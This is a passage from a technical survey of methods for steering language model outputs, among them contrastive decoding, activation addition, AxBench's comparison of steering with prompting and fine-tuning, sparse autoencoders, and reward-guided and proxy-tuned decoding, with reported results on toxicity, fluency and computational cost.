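Neither model needs any training for this, but the score can penalise correct tokens that are easy to predict. After the first fragment of "unicorn", both models give the ending a probability of about 0.99, so its score is almost zero, and a bad continuation can score higher. The method therefore considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the most likely token under the large model. When the large model gives one token nearly all the probability, that token is the only candidate.

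Without this restriction, perplexity rose from about 18 to 200,000. But Mitchell and colleagues found that adding truncation to emulated fine-tuning made little difference. One reason may be that their formula multiplies the ratio by the large model's probability, which keeps most nonsensical tokens unlikely, while contrastive decoding uses only the ratio.

The tests used a 13-billion-parameter OPT model and GPT-2 XL as the large models, and covered news, Wikipedia articles and stories. On average, human judges preferred the contrastive text to nucleus-sampled text 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. The method did not help with summarisation, where even a small model's most likely output tends to be good.

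### Fixed vectors in place of gradient updates

PPLM computes new gradients for every token. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, who call PPLM "an early antecedent", replace the gradients with a single vector computed in advance. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations at one layer. It then adds the difference to the activations for the user's prompt:

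h ← h + c · (h_Love − h_Hate)

The coefficient c sets the control strength. The method needs no classifier, labelled data or backward pass. It has no counterpart to PPLM's KL penalty, so the user has to find a layer and a value of c that keep the text readable.

With this vector, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of texts containing a wedding-related word from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent. Adding the vector could also push the text off topic. Given an opening about walking up to a friend, the model began introducing an episode of a programme called "Wedding Season".

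The effect on toxicity was much smaller. On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, activation addition lowered the toxicity score of a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112 and raised its perplexity from 8.9 to 13.8. For Llama 3, toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108 and perplexity rose from 6.3 to 6.7. The paper's table also lists a toxicity score of 0.128 for FUDGE, but that result comes from a different study, which used GPT-2 Medium, so it doesn't show which method reduces toxicity more.

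*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a larger scale, using two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The models had to work a given concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that just repeated "Golden Gate Bridge" would score zero overall.

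Their simplest steering method extends activation addition from one pair of prompts to many examples. It subtracts the average activation on ordinary answers from the average on answers that contain the concept. The benchmark also covers sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labelled data to split activations into many separate features. A user can steer with the feature whose description best matches the concept.

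Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the steering methods, only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came close. It learns its vector by training on examples, so its advantage suggests that a plain difference of averages is a poor way to choose a steering direction. Differences of averages did well at detecting whether a text contains a concept, so a direction that reliably detects a concept may still be poor for steering.

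Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference of averages on both tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result understates how well sparse autoencoders can work. When they used labelled examples to select and name the features, sparse autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. But this approach gives up part of the original appeal of sparse autoencoders, which was to find useful directions without labels.

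### Tokenisers, access, cost and fluency

RAD's reward model scores text, so it can steer a base model that uses a different tokeniser. However, Deng and Raffel found weaker control when they used a GPT-2 reward model to steer LLaMA. At β = 100, the toxicity probability was 0.005 for GPT-2 Large and 0.081 for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. They suspect that differences in how the two models split text distort the rewards, and recommend a reward model from the same family as the base model. Proxy-tuning is stricter and requires the models to share a vocabulary. Hayase and colleagues avoid this requirement by combining predictions one byte at a time. Their steered Llama 3.1 model consistently outperformed both the untuned version and the small tuned expert.

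Getting access to a commercial model's probabilities is harder. When Liu and colleagues applied proxy-tuning to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they could test it only on multiple-choice questions about recent news. Accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, using an expert trained on articles retrieved for those same questions. Huang and colleagues observed that no provider offered full access to logits, and that such access would also let users override a model's safety training.

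Small guiding models have added proportionally less computation as base models have grown. Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD multiplies computation by 3.4 with GPT-2 Large but adds only about 3 percent with the largest LLaMA. Mitchell and colleagues made emulated fine-tuning about 2.5 times as fast with speculative sampling, using the small tuned model to propose tokens. On one set of questions, it then generated 15.1 tokens per second, compared with 9.3 for the large chat model alone. DeAL still requires a lot of computation because the amount it needs grows with the base model. In its keyword test, it looked up to 32 tokens ahead for each of ten candidates, so the model could generate 320 tokens to choose one.

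Strong steering still damages the text. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, RAD at β = 100 reduced the toxicity probability from 0.212 to 0.072 and raised perplexity from 12.9 to 15.1. At β = 500, the toxicity probability fell to 0.016, but perplexity rose to 30.0 and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.81 to 0.69.
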